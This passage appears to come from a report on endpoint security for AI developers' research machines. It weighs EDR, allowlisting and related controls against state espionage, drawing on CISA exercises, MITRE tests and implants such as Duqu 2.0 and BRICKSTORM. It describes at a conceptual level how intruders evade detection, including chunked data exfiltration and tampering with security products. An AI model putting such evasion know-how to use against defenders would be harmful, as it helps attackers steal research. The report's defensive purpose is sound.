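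The testers then found a web shell, a hidden page that lets someone run commands on a server, which an earlier security tester had left behind. The defenders began a serious search only after CISA told the organisation about it. Over several weeks they removed most of the testers' access to Linux machines, leaving implants on only four. They had less success on Windows, where the testers had taken over the domain about two weeks after getting in.

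According to CISA, EDR detected only a few of the testers' programs. The testers had avoided well-known tools and made some files too large for the product to send for analysis. One group of old machines had no EDR, and the testers stayed on them undetected until the end of the test.

Most of the useful detection came from records other than EDR alerts. Defenders traced the testers by analysing which machines were connecting to each other and by noticing the odd use of the SSH key. CISA concluded that the organisation had relied too heavily on EDR and had too little protection in the network. It is unclear how much earlier the defenders would have found the testers had they read the first alert.

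On the Linux part of the network, hundreds of users kept their home folders on one shared server, as is common on GPU clusters. Once the testers had full control of one machine connected to that server, a risky setting let them read everyone's files. They collected 61 private SSH keys, including two that gave full control of hundreds of servers. EDR on a researcher's laptop could not have recorded any of this, because the keys were on the shared server.

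In a second phase the testers staged 13 events that were meant to provoke a response. Some of the results show how narrow the automatic protection was:

- Endpoint protection removed a well-known malicious file from one of the servers that run the domain.
- Nobody noticed when the testers used a powerful administrator's account to run commands on several machines.
- An alert for new domain administrators existed, but someone had switched it off. It worked once staff turned it back on.
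- An attempt to send out one gigabyte of mock sensitive data failed, probably because a network proxy blocked it. The testers then sent the data in 100-megabyte pieces, and it got through. Defenders blocked the connection hours later.
- Only two of nine users reported simulated ransomware on their screens.

The data test is particularly discouraging for anyone guarding research code, which would fit comfortably inside one of the smaller pieces.

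Containing an intrusion can also disrupt operations. At one point, the defenders could have contained the testers only by shutting down a critical server, which would have taken hundreds of systems offline. An AI developer might face the same choice over the machine that schedules jobs on its GPU cluster, and it should decide beforehand who may shut that machine down, including at night.

In all four organisations from these three advisories, the testers used or reached the server that manages Windows machines. At Organization B, the password that got them into the domain came from this server. Paganini reports that CISA now advises protecting management servers as strictly as the servers that run the domain. The Stryker attack is another reason for AI developers to do this, whether or not they use Windows.

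### MITRE's product evaluations

CISA's exercises test an organisation's people and configuration as well as its software. MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, tests products more directly by imitating a known group's attack and recording how each product responds. The round published in December 2025 had two scenarios (MITRE, 2025). One imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks staff into giving up their logins, and the other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group.

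Eleven companies took part in MITRE's 2025 evaluations, and several advertised detection rates of 100%, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025). MITRE doesn't rank the products. A perfect score means a product detected the steps MITRE chose to test, but a buyer also needs to know how many other alerts the product raised.

*MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by the market research company Forrester, found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET each produced only a handful of detections per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Forrester thinks the first three mostly grouped related alerts better and did not necessarily record less. Many of the detections from Sophos and Trend Micro were also rated low or medium, and some consoles may hide alerts with those ratings. Hiding them would make the product more pleasant to use,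 but the alerts that mattered in CISA's August 2026 exercises had the same ratings.

MITRE also ran a test in which every action was harmless, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked at least one. False alarms had been worse in the 2024 round. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told CyberScoop in remarks that MITRE republished that some products in that round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. MITRE dropped another 2025 test, about changes to trusted login systems, because it was too hard to distinguish an attacker's actions from an administrator's. Since MITRE had this difficulty with a scenario it wrote itself, a security operations center will struggle to distinguish an attacker's actions from a researcher's unscripted work.

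The evaluations have other limits as a guide for research machines:

- Participation fell from 19 companies in 2024 to 11, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among the absentees. A buyer can't use the 2025 results to compare their products with the others.
- Companies used different combinations of tools. Some added network, email or cloud monitoring, so their results don't isolate what EDR contributed.
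- MITRE describes its method as a collaboration between its experts and the vendors. A vendor's specialists can probably get more out of a product than a small SOC on a Friday evening.
- The 2025 environment had Windows and Linux machines and cloud services. MITRE had included a macOS scenario in 2024, with malware that misused legitimate Mac utilities, but neither round imitates a team that compiles code and installs packages all day.

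Forrester also found that many products lacked visibility into unmanaged devices, those without the company's security software. Its examples include test networks where machines can't run the usual protections. An experimental GPU workstation that the security team has exempted from EDR would be in the same position, as were the old machines in CISA's November 2024 advisory.

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos were among the companies that joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British testing company SE Labs. If vendors join different testing programmes, buyers may find it harder to compare their products.

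### Other tests of detection

Academic researchers compared the detection rules in several commercial products and found that 53 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, or 27.7%, had no rule in any of them. One common reason was that the known ways to detect a technique would raise too many false alerts. When the researchers left out rules rated low or medium risk, coverage fell by about half, to 25–26% of techniques, so an organisation that ignores everything below "high" loses much of its coverage.

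Coverage of the catalogue is still a crude measure. A rule for one well-known tool may count as covering a technique that attackers can carry out in a dozen ways, as the federal agency discovered with its rule for one implant. A missing rule may also matter little if the product detects another step the intruder has to take.

Commercial tests give very different impressions. AV-Comparatives, an independent testing laboratory, passed 11 of 14 products in its 2026 enterprise test (*Toughest Test Yet*, 2026). Picus Security found that defences blocked only 37% of attackers' actions after a compromise, in research that drew on more than 338 million simulated attacks (*Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions*, 2026). Picus sells attack simulations, so it benefits when customers worry about gaps in their defences. The same research found defences improving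 overall, according to Underhill (*Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, 2026).

Both results may be accurate. A product can pass a laboratory test by stopping an attack at one point, while a simulation counts every later action separately. The 37% figure also measures blocking, and EDR often records an action without blocking it. Neither number measures the chance that a SOC would catch an intruder on a research workstation.

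An AI developer can measure that itself at little cost. A willing researcher could run a harmless program that opens a decoy key, creates a startup entry and contacts a company-owned server. Ideally, the test would take place on a Friday evening, without warning the analysts. The security team would then record whether EDR raised an alert, how long someone took to read it, and when the key stopped working. Repeating the test on a Mac, a Linux workstation and inside a container would show which machines need attention first.

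## How well do the controls stop state-grade implants?

An intelligence service can combine several techniques in one operation, and each of the four controls works against only some of them. The documented techniques fall into six classes. Intruders may log in with stolen credentials and use tools already on the machine, keep an implant only in memory, or run malware that has a valid signature. They may also exploit a flaw in an approved program, take over the kernel, or alter the firmware that runs before the kernel.

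The table gives a judgement for each control on a research machine, assuming a careful organisation whose analysts read their alerts.

| Technique | Managed configuration | Disk encryption | Allowlisting | EDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials and built-in tools | Prevents some, if services refuse unrecognised machines | Nothing, unless the thief takes a machine that is off | Nothing, because the tools are approved | May detect unusual logins |
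| Memory-only implant | Prevents little, though a forced restart clears it | Nothing | Prevents it if the implant first arrives as a file that the rules cover | May detect what the implant does |
| Stolen or abused signature | Prevents some, by withholding the rights needed to install a driver | Nothing | Prevents it, unless a rule approves that signer | May detect an unfamiliar signer |
| Flaw in an approved program | Prevents it only if a fix exists | Nothing | Nothing at first, but may block a second program | May detect the program acting oddly |
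| Kernel compromise | Prevents it only if a fix exists | Nothing | Nothing afterwards, but may block the program that attacks the kernel | May detect the steps before it, but is unreliable afterwards |
| Firmware implant | Prevents some on suitable hardware, and may detect changes at startup | May reveal changed firmware with some settings | Nothing afterwards, but may block the tools that install it | May detect later stages, or the implant itself if the product scans firmware |

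Disk encryption does little against state-grade implants because the machine is nearly always unlocked, though it still matters if an intelligence service steals the laptop.

### Stolen credentials and devices without EDR

A suspected Chinese espionage group has used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM to spy on US law firms, software providers and technology companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, had investigated since March 2025. The group mostly installed the backdoor on network appliances, such as firewalls and storage systems. These devices run their maker's own software and usually can't run EDR.

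The malware on these appliances probably captured administrators' logins. The group used valid logins to reach the server that manages the victim's virtual machines. In at least two cases, it then used that server's normal copying function to duplicate important servers, including some that stored passwords. In several cases, it logged in to the victim's internal code store through the ordinary web page and downloaded whole repositories.

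For an AI developer, that download could be the entire theft. No unapproved program would run on any laptop, so allowlisting would have nothing to block. Managed configuration could help if the code store required a certificate from a recognised machine. Checking only that a connection came from inside the company network would not be enough, because the group sent its traffic through the appliances it had already compromised.

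EDR on nearby machines can partly make up for the lack of EDR on an appliance. A firewall should almost never log in to a Windows desktop, so Yoder and colleagues recommend searching for such logins. These logins are much easier to judge than a researcher's late-night activity, because an appliance does roughly the same few things every day.

The group went unnoticed for 393 days on average. By then, many victims no longer had the logs that might have shown how it got in. In several cases the group had removed its backdoor, which investigators found only in old backups. At one victim, the group installed a new copy after the investigation had begun, with a timer that kept it silent for months.

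This evidence comes from appliances and servers, not researchers' laptops. But AI developers also use firewalls and storage systems, and an experimental workstation without EDR would give an intruder much the same advantage.

### Duqu 2.0 at Kaspersky

In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky found an implant on its own network. The intruders had used code that ran only in memory, a stolen signing certificate and a kernel flaw. The case was an unusually hard test of endpoint security, because the victim made security software and had fully patched the machines where the attack began.

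Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015) traces the attack to an employee's computer in a small Asia-Pacific office. The company suspects the intruders got in through a deceptive email, but they had erased a mailbox and browsing history that might have confirmed it. It also suspects they used a zero-day, since the computer had every available update. The intruders then apparently used a second flaw to take over the Windows domain, and a third gave them control of the kernel.

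#### Code that existed only in memory

The intruders spread the implant with Windows Installer, which administrators use every day to install software on other machines. Each package unpacked its contents into memory, and the implant tried to delete its traces from the drive. Restarting a machine removed the implant, but the intruders could reinfect it from another machine. They picked rarely restarted servers as relay points.

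A strict allowlisting policy that covered installation packages and libraries might have blocked the package before its code reached memory, but a tool that checks only program launches would have let Windows Installer run. Once the intruders controlled the domain, though, they might have been able to change the policy.

EDR has to detect an implant like this by its behaviour, for example when a system program starts reading another program's memory. The implant had different encryption and file names in each attack, so a rule written for one copy would probably have missed the next. Detection would be even harder on a research machine, where PyTorch and other legitimate tools routinely create code in memory.

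#### A signature from Foxconn

To get back in after restarts, the intruders installed a driver on servers that connected the company network to the internet. The driver had the valid signature that 64-bit Windows requires. Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 persistence module* identifies the signer as Foxconn (Hon Hai), which assembles iPhones. Foxconn had used the same certificate in 2013 to sign genuine drivers for Dell laptops.

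The usual Windows check for a valid signature was therefore no defence. An allowlist of the organisation's driver suppliers would have blocked the file unless Foxconn was one of them. Such a list is more realistic on a research workstation than a strict list of programs, because researchers run new Python scripts every hour but install new drivers only occasionally. The list would have to allow the GPU driver.

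Kaspersky found no other malware signed with the certificates used for the Duqu drivers, and the group seemed never to use a certificate twice. This suggests that the group had other certificates in reserve. Reusing one would also have been risky, because investigators who had found it once could search for it elsewhere.

#### Control of the kernel

The third flaw gave the intruders the highest privileges in Windows, which they used to alter Kaspersky's own product in memory so that it treated the implant as trusted and stopped monitoring it. The product's self-defence feature, which normally keeps malware from shutting the product down, then protected the implant.

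The same problem affects any allowlisting or EDR product that gets its information from the kernel. After a kernel compromise, defenders need evidence from elsewhere, such as network records, login records on a server, or an alert from a decoy key. But the intruder has to run some code before attacking the kernel. Allowlisting can block that code if it arrives as a new program, and EDR may send a record of it to its server before the intruder can interfere.

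Costin Raiu, Kaspersky's research director, told a reader of the company's *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0* that EMET, Microsoft's exploit-blocking tool at the time, couldn't have stopped the Duqu 2.0 exploit. Kaspersky reported the underlying flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on 9 June 2015, a day before Kaspersky announced the intrusion.

#### How Kaspersky found it

According to Kaspersky's *Duqu is back* (2015), the company was testing a prototype product for detecting advanced attacks when the prototype detected signs of an attack on the company's own network. Engadget (2015) reported that the rarity of the Foxconn certificate also raised suspicion. The accounts are compatible, since one clue may have led to the other.

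Kaspersky dates the Duqu 2.0 attack on its own systems to 2014 and found it in early spring 2015. Dark Reading's *Duqu 2.0 Attack On Kaspersky Lab Opens Chilling New Chapter* says only that the attack had lasted for months. Few AI developers have a team of malware researchers comparable to Kaspersky's, so most should probably expect to take longer to find a similar attack.

### Flaws in programs that everyone trusts

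When attackers exploit a zero-day in an approved program, managed configuration has no fix to install and allowlisting has no unknown program to block. Such attacks are now common. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations, estimates that attackers begin exploiting a flaw on average seven days before the fix comes out (Kutscher, 2026).

Two recent cases involved products that companies had deliberately installed. In one, the security company Volexity discovered in September 2025 that intruders were using a flaw in Egnyte's Storage Sync to install BRICKSTORM (The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw let them turn limited access to the system into full control. Egnyte released a fix in March 2026, so even an organisation that installed every update within an hour would have been exposed for those six months.

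The investigation began with unusual network traffic from a Linux appliance, according to VPN Central's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*. It eventually covered a firewall, a storage device and a company that managed the victim's IT. The intruders had been in parts of the network for at least 18 months.

The other case involved Dell's RecoverPoint, a product that protects virtual machines against data loss. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that a related group had exploited it since at least mid-2024. Dell had built a fixed administrator password into the product, so anyone who knew the password could log in.

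On a research laptop, the equivalent would be a flaw in the browser, the code editor or a messaging app. The four controls can still help after an intruder exploits it. If the intruder uses the browser to start a new program, allowlisting may block that program, and if the browser opens an SSH key, EDR may record it. Managed configuration can also remove unneeded programs, which leaves fewer flaws to exploit.

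Phones have been a particular gap because security products can monitor much less on an iPhone than on a Mac. In September, the security company Calif (2026) described an iPhone flaw that attackers were already using, possibly through WhatsApp and without the victim tapping anything. Calif also found Apple's EndpointSecurity interface, on which Mac sensors rely, in a test version of iOS 27.2. That might eventually bring something like EDR to phones, but we don't yet know which products Apple will allow to use the interface.

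### Firmware implants

A PC's startup firmware sits in a chip on the motherboard, so an implant there survives if someone erases or replaces the drive or reinstalls the operating system. The implant also starts before any security software, and Rapid7 (2024) notes that defenders then have to assume it may defeat their tools.

Boutin and Vachon (2018), in *Malware Buried Deep Down The SPI Flash*, documented LoJax, the first implant of this kind found in a real attack. They attributed it to Sednit, a group that the US government links to Russian military intelligence. They found it after altered copies of LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program, led them to look deeper in the machine.

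The third publicly known case was MoonBounce. Kaspersky attributes it, with medium to high confidence, to the Chinese-speaking group APT41 or someone close to it. Each time the machine started, the altered firmware put a malicious driver into the Windows kernel, and the driver started a program that tried to download more malware. None of these components left a trace on the drive.

Kaspersky's firmware scanner, part of its products since early 2019, detected MoonBounce on a single machine in spring 2021. Kaspersky also writes that its researchers learned of the compromise from the scanner's logs at the end of 2021. If both dates are right, months may have passed before anyone examined the detection. The implant's age is unknown, but the attackers' servers had been running since at least March 2020, about a year before the detection.

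Kaspersky couldn't establish how the implant got into the firmware but assumes the attackers installed it remotely. They would have needed extensive control of the machine first, so the other controls could have stopped them earlier. The LoJax attackers, for example, used a driver from a legitimate hardware utility to reach the firmware. A strict list of permitted drivers could have blocked that driver even though it wasn't malicious.

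Kaspersky recommends Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks the firmware's signature before the firmware runs, which ordinary verified boot does not do. The computer's manufacturer has to set up Boot Guard, so an organisation needs to ask about it when buying machines, and a workstation assembled from parts may not have it.

Attestation can reveal altered firmware if the management server has the correct fingerprint. Keeping these fingerprints is manageable for 500 identical laptops but harder for 40 workstations with different motherboards and firmware versions. BitLocker can also give a warning if its settings tie the unlocking key to the firmware, because a change would trigger a prompt for the recovery key. But ordinary firmware updates can trigger the same prompt, so many people would enter the key and carry on.

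MoonBounce was one of several implants in the victim's network. Others were more ordinary malware that ran on other machines and contacted some of the same servers as MoonBounce. A security team that finds such malware should therefore check the firmware of nearby machines before concluding that new drives have solved the problem.

### How long espionage goes unnoticed

Kutscher's figures for 2025 are the best current guide to how long intruders stay hidden. Across all Mandiant's cases, the median time before the victim learned of the intrusion was 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant says these two kinds of case largely explain the overall rise.

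Part of the difference arises because ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, while spies benefit from staying undetected longer. An AI developer worried about theft of its research should therefore plan around the espionage figure rather than the 14-day median.

Even 122 days is probably too low, because Mandiant can measure only the intrusions that somebody has discovered. Suppose a state breaks into nine companies. Five discover the intrusion, after 30, 60, 122, 200 and 400 days, a median of 122 days. The other four still haven't discovered it after 500 days. Including them raises the median to 400 days.

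Nobody knows how many such companies exist. The Stack reported that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organisations that searched for BRICKSTORM to find that the attackers had been in their networks for some time. His forecast is plausible, given how long the attackers stayed on average.

Missing logs can shorten the estimates too. If a company keeps logs for 90 days and the intruder arrived 300 days ago, investigators may find no trace older than 90 days and date the intrusion from there. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending appliances' logs to a central store. If intruders stay more than a year, an AI developer would need at least two years of logs to have a good chance of finding the start of the intrusion.

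The 393-day figure for BRICKSTORM is an average, so a few very long intrusions could raise it a lot, and it covers one campaign by a group that specialises in staying hidden. It therefore doesn't show that espionage intrusions in general now last three times as long as Kutscher's median.

### Hardware memory protection

Newer processors can stop some attacks that use zero-days, which are flaws that no update fixes yet. Many of the most powerful are memory corruption flaws, which let an attacker make a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Apple introduced a defence against them in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and its M5 Macs have it too.

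Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how the system gives each block of memory a secret tag when a program requests it. The processor then checks that the program presents the same tag each time it uses the block. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a program that writes past the end of its block produces a mismatch, and the system can shut it down. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, which catches programs that try to use a block after releasing it.

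The processor compares the tags before it allows the memory access. Some earlier designs could report a mismatch after the access, which left an attacker a short time to act. Apple combines the tags with software that keeps different kinds of data in separate areas of memory, so it needs the slower tag checks only for smaller blocks.

Apple's own attack team tried to adapt real spyware attacks from the previous three years to defeat the new protection, but could not get any of them to work, even by substituting new flaws. A few kinds of memory flaw remained usable, such as one that stays inside a single block of memory, but Apple considers them rare and unreliable.

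In May 2026 Calif demonstrated the first public attack on the macOS kernel that worked on an M5 Mac despite this protection, which Apple had spent five years developing. According to TechRadar, Calif built the attack in five days with help from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available to only a few companies.

That comparison makes the protection look weaker than it is. Calif's attack needed two flaws and started from a program already running on the Mac, so an intruder would still have needed a way in. Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* acknowledges that Apple's overlapping defences still block many classes of flaw. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (Tsai, 2026) quotes another assessment that calls the protection "a real improvement".

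The protection makes a recent Mac a better choice for a researcher who is likely to interest a foreign state, but it doesn't cover a Linux workstation with an Intel or AMD processor. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen token or a password built into a product, since neither involves memory corruption.

### Zero-days that AI finds

AI has made zero-days easier to find. Calif reported 38 flaws to Apple between March and late July 2026, a large number for a small company. An intelligence service with a good model and a few experts could presumably do something similar and keep the flaws secret.

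AI also shortens the time between the release of a fix and attacks on machines that haven't installed it. On 6 August 2026 Apple released an emergency update for a flaw in Screen Sharing, a feature for controlling a Mac remotely. Calif reports in *No Country for Old Passwords* that it had a working exploit about four hours after it began studying the update. The Next Web's *An AI agent built a working exploit for this macOS flaw* reports that Calif used an AI agent and that criminals were using the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners by 12 August.

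An organisation that used the full two days RAND allows for critical updates could have left its Macs open to such an exploit for most of that time. The attacks reported in August hit Macs whose Screen Sharing was reachable from the internet, so turning the feature off through managed configuration could have prevented them. Such settings become more valuable as AI speeds up attacks, because they work before anyone has found the flaw.

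Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Each flaw that Calif reports and Apple fixes might be one that a state was saving. Intelligence services don't publish what they find, so it is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more. The answer may well differ between a phone that updates itself overnight and a GPU workstation whose owner postpones restarts.

### Do the controls raise a state's costs?

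A reader commenting on Kaspersky's announcement of Duqu 2.0 asked how other companies could protect their networks if a security company couldn't protect its own. Some of the experts RAND consulted had similar doubts about stopping the strongest states, and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections leave targeted attacks by states out of scope. On this view, ordinary endpoint controls are almost irrelevant to a state because it can buy or build whatever it needs to get past them. The long periods that state attackers have spent undetected in networks suggest that this often happens.

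The opposing view is that the controls force a state to use scarce tools and risk losing them. Kaspersky described the Duqu attack as a huge bet that the intruders lost. They had used up to three zero-days, and Raiu thought the costs "must have been very high". By the time Kaspersky published its findings, Microsoft had fixed the last flaw. Publication made the implant's design public and let other companies search for the Foxconn certificate. The discovery also exposed separate spying operations at venues for the nuclear talks with Iran.

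The group behind the BRICKSTORM backdoor consistently chose devices that couldn't run EDR, which is some evidence that EDR changes what intruders do. A Windows version of the backdoor seems to exist, but Mandiant had not found it in any of its investigations. The group may have preferred appliances for other reasons, such as the passwords that pass through them. Still, if EDR made no difference, one would expect Mandiant to have found the Windows version at least occasionally.

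Suppose a state would have to replace its implant and the software flaws it exploits if one victim exposed them. The expected cost of attacking one more company is then roughly the cost of replacing them multiplied by the chance that the company exposes them.

| Situation | Cost of replacing the tools | Chance of exposure | Expected cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim has weak detection | $2 million | 1% | $20,000 |
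| Victim has good detection | $2 million | 20% | $400,000 |
| Victim has good detection, and AI makes new tools cheap | $100,000 | 20% | $20,000 |

Good detection makes the attack twenty times as expensive, even though it misses the implant four times out of five. But if AI cuts the cost of new tools to a twentieth, the attack costs the state no more than it did without detection. This calculation leaves out the diplomatic damage from exposure and the loss of other operations, which AI doesn't reduce.

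Intruders may already be able to replace exposed implants quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that intruders began replacing BRICKSTORM with a newer backdoor, GRIMBOLT, in September 2025, the same month Google published its account of the BRICKSTORM intrusions. The timing may be a coincidence, but having a replacement ready must have made the exposure less disruptive for the intruders.

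Whether higher costs deter a state also depends on the target's value. An extra $400,000 might persuade a state to skip a minor supplier, particularly if it wants to attack fifty of them. It would hardly matter in an OC5 operation, for which RAND allows a budget of up to $1 billion. A leading AI developer is likely to be a high priority for several countries, so higher costs may limit how often they attack it and how long they keep their access, but probably won't deter them altogether.

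The controls are worth having against a state, but the case for them is weaker on research machines than on ordinary office laptops. An intelligence service has no reason to risk a kernel exploit if it can get the same code through a poisoned Python package or a token copied from a researcher's browser. It will need its scarce tools only where the organisation has already closed those easier routes.

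## How much do the controls slow researchers, and what reduces the cost?

Endpoint controls delay researchers by blocking programs they need, slowing file access and builds, breaking drivers or debuggers, and occasionally crashing the whole machine. The best measurements are of slowdowns, and they come from servers and standard test programs. None of the tests described here timed machine-learning researchers at work, so an AI developer should treat the figures as a rough guide and measure its own jobs.

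### Slower file access and builds

An EDR sensor does a little work each time a program opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network. A training job that keeps the GPU busy with data already in memory causes few of these events, but installing packages, compiling code and reading a million small images cause many.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are we there yet?*, measured how much three open-source tools that record system activity (auditd, Sysdig and LTTng) slow programs on Linux. They ran seven programs on eight machines, with and without each tool. The table shows how much longer six of the programs took on a physical machine with 32 processor cores, the closest match to a research workstation.

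| Test program | Main work | auditd | Sysdig | LTTng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark | Creating and changing many small files | 78% | 22% | 18% |
| Redis | Answering database requests | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| Nginx | Serving web pages | 35% | 16% | 12% |
| 7-ZIP | Compressing data | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Django | Running a Python web application | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| OpenSSL | Calculating signatures | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

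The worst result was on a single-core virtual machine, where auditd made Nginx take about nine times as long because the two programs competed for the core. Few researchers work on single-core machines, but some automated tests run on them.

These figures may be too low, because the tools only saved their records in memory, while a real sensor also has to analyse them and send them to a server. But a commercial EDR product may record fewer events than auditd does, so you can't predict from the table how much a particular product would slow a build.

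Newer Linux sensors use eBPF. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, tested eBPF on a 24-core server, recording one kind of event at a time. Recording new network connections or processes used about 1–2% more processor time, and recording file creation used about 7–13% more.

They also tested complete recording systems. The eAudit system, which monitors 81 kinds of request to the kernel, added 12% overhead on the file test and lost no records. CamFlow added 45% and still lost about 96% of the records. A sensor that noticeably slows a build may therefore be missing most of what happens during it, so a security team should check for lost events as well as slowdown.

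One busy program can also slow others. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) found that Sysdig's overhead rises when a single program produces a flood of events. On a shared workstation, one researcher's large build could slow a colleague's job.

There is less evidence about commercial products. Microsoft warns that Defender may perform poorly on Linux when programs use a lot of processor time, disk or memory in a short period, and that two security products on one machine may conflict. It has replaced auditd with eBPF in Defender, partly to reduce the overhead of monitoring file access. In Red Hat's *Heavy Load AVG after install EDR CyberReason*, a customer reports that the load on its servers almost doubled after it installed an EDR product on their virtual machines. Load counts tasks running or waiting, so the customer's jobs didn't necessarily take twice as long.

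Dong and colleagues interviewed ten managers who make or use EDR products, and eight ranked the burden on the protected machines as the most important factor in choosing one. In a separate questionnaire with 37 usable responses, the most common limit was a slowdown of less than 3%. None of the file-heavy results in the table meets that limit.

A sensor can save time by filtering out events before recording them. When Houssel and colleagues recorded only one container, the overhead on the process test was 0.45%, compared with 1.66% when they recorded everything and discarded the rest afterwards. However, recording only one container leaves no records of activity outside it.

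### Broken drivers and debuggers

Security controls slow builds more often than they break tools, but a researcher can lose a whole day to a broken tool. For example, verified boot may reject her GPU driver, fapolicyd may block a container, or an automatic EDR rule may shut down her debugger.

Researchers spend much of the lost time finding the cause. A researcher who sees only a generic error may reinstall the driver twice before suspecting the security software. North Pole Security warns that blocking a program without any notification can lead to hours of confused debugging. A message that names the control and the rule is an easy improvement. It also reveals a little about the rules to an intruder, but an intruder can usually find out by trial and error which programs don't run.

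The sensor's design also affects how often it breaks. Houssel and colleagues note that a traditional kernel module must be adapted and built separately for each kernel version. eBPF programs move between versions more easily, though some of the kernel interfaces they use still change. A research group that upgrades its kernels every month should ask a vendor how quickly its sensor supports new versions.

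### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon EDR product on Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024), the update was a configuration file meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Falcon read the file inside the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole computer. Many machines then kept restarting or got stuck in recovery mode.

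Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 took down 8.5 million Windows devices, according to the Axios article *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024). The trade site CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

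The update contained a mismatched number of inputs, which CrowdStrike's testing system failed to catch, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike*. The company has made several changes since:

- It added a check to the part of the sensor that reads these files and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).
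- It now releases such updates in stages, starting with a small "canary" group, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* describes.
- It gives customers more control over when they receive the updates, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*.

With staged release, some machines get new detection rules later than others. That seems worthwhile for most research machines, because a fault like the one in July 2024 crashes the first group almost immediately, so even a few hours' delay would protect the rest.

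Microsoft has also changed Windows so that security products can run outside the kernel, like ordinary apps. It announced a private preview of the platform that allows this in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). Sophos and Bitdefender plan to release their first products using it by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to follow in the first quarter of 2027.

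The move away from kernel drivers is only partial so far. In *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, Cimpanu (2026) reports that products from eight vendors will rely far less on kernel drivers, but CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel protection. A product that keeps a kernel driver can still crash the machine.

Moving security software out of the kernel may also weaken protection. Before the platform's release, Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows internals, told CIO Dive that software outside the kernel would learn about a new program only after it had started, perhaps too late to stop it. The finished platform lets products block events, which should answer at least part of that objection. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, also objected that malware running at the same privilege level as the security product has a better chance of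 disabling it. Microsoft doesn't explain in its announcement how the platform prevents this.

Microsoft has developed Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators send a fix remotely to machines that won't start. That would help researchers who work from home, particularly those without the recovery key for their encrypted drive.

The faulty update was for Windows only, so a research group using Macs and Linux workstations could have kept working unless it depended on Windows servers. On Linux, an eBPF sensor is less likely to crash the machine than a kernel module, because the kernel checks the sensor's code before running it. But the sensor can still slow the machine down, and a bad allowlisting policy can make the machine unusable without crashing it.

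### What 1,000 blocked programs a week would cost

Suppose an AI developer has 500 researchers, and allowlisting blocks two programs a week for each of them, or 1,000 in total. If researchers lose 30 minutes per block filing a request and waiting, the organisation loses 500 hours a week, the work of more than 12 full-time people. If they can resolve each block in one minute, it loses about 17 hours a week.

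A few slow cases could undo much of the improvement. If 950 of 1,000 blocks took one minute each and the other 50 took two hours each, the total delay would be about 116 hours, with 100 of those hours coming from the slow cases. The security team should track its slowest approvals as well as the typical one.

The table compares all four costs for the same 500 researchers. All the assumptions are invented, so an organisation should replace them with its own figures.

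| Cost | Assumption | Average hours lost per week |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked programs, slow approval | Two blocks a week each, 30 minutes per block | 500 |
| Blocked programs, fast approval | Two blocks a week each, one minute per block | 17 |
| Slower file access and builds | Two hours of file-heavy waiting a week each, 10% longer | 100 |
| Broken drivers and debuggers | 150 Linux users lose four hours once a quarter | 46 |
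| Outage | Everyone loses an eight-hour day once every five years | 15 |

Under these assumptions, slow approvals delay researchers about three times as much as slowdowns, broken tools and outages combined. Once approvals are fast, slow builds cause the most delay. Outages cause the least delay on average, but an outage affects everyone at once and could come the day before a conference deadline.

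The 30-minute figure could be too high or too low. A researcher may do something useful while she waits, or she may lose her train of thought and need another half hour to recover it.

### Monitoring periods and staged rollout

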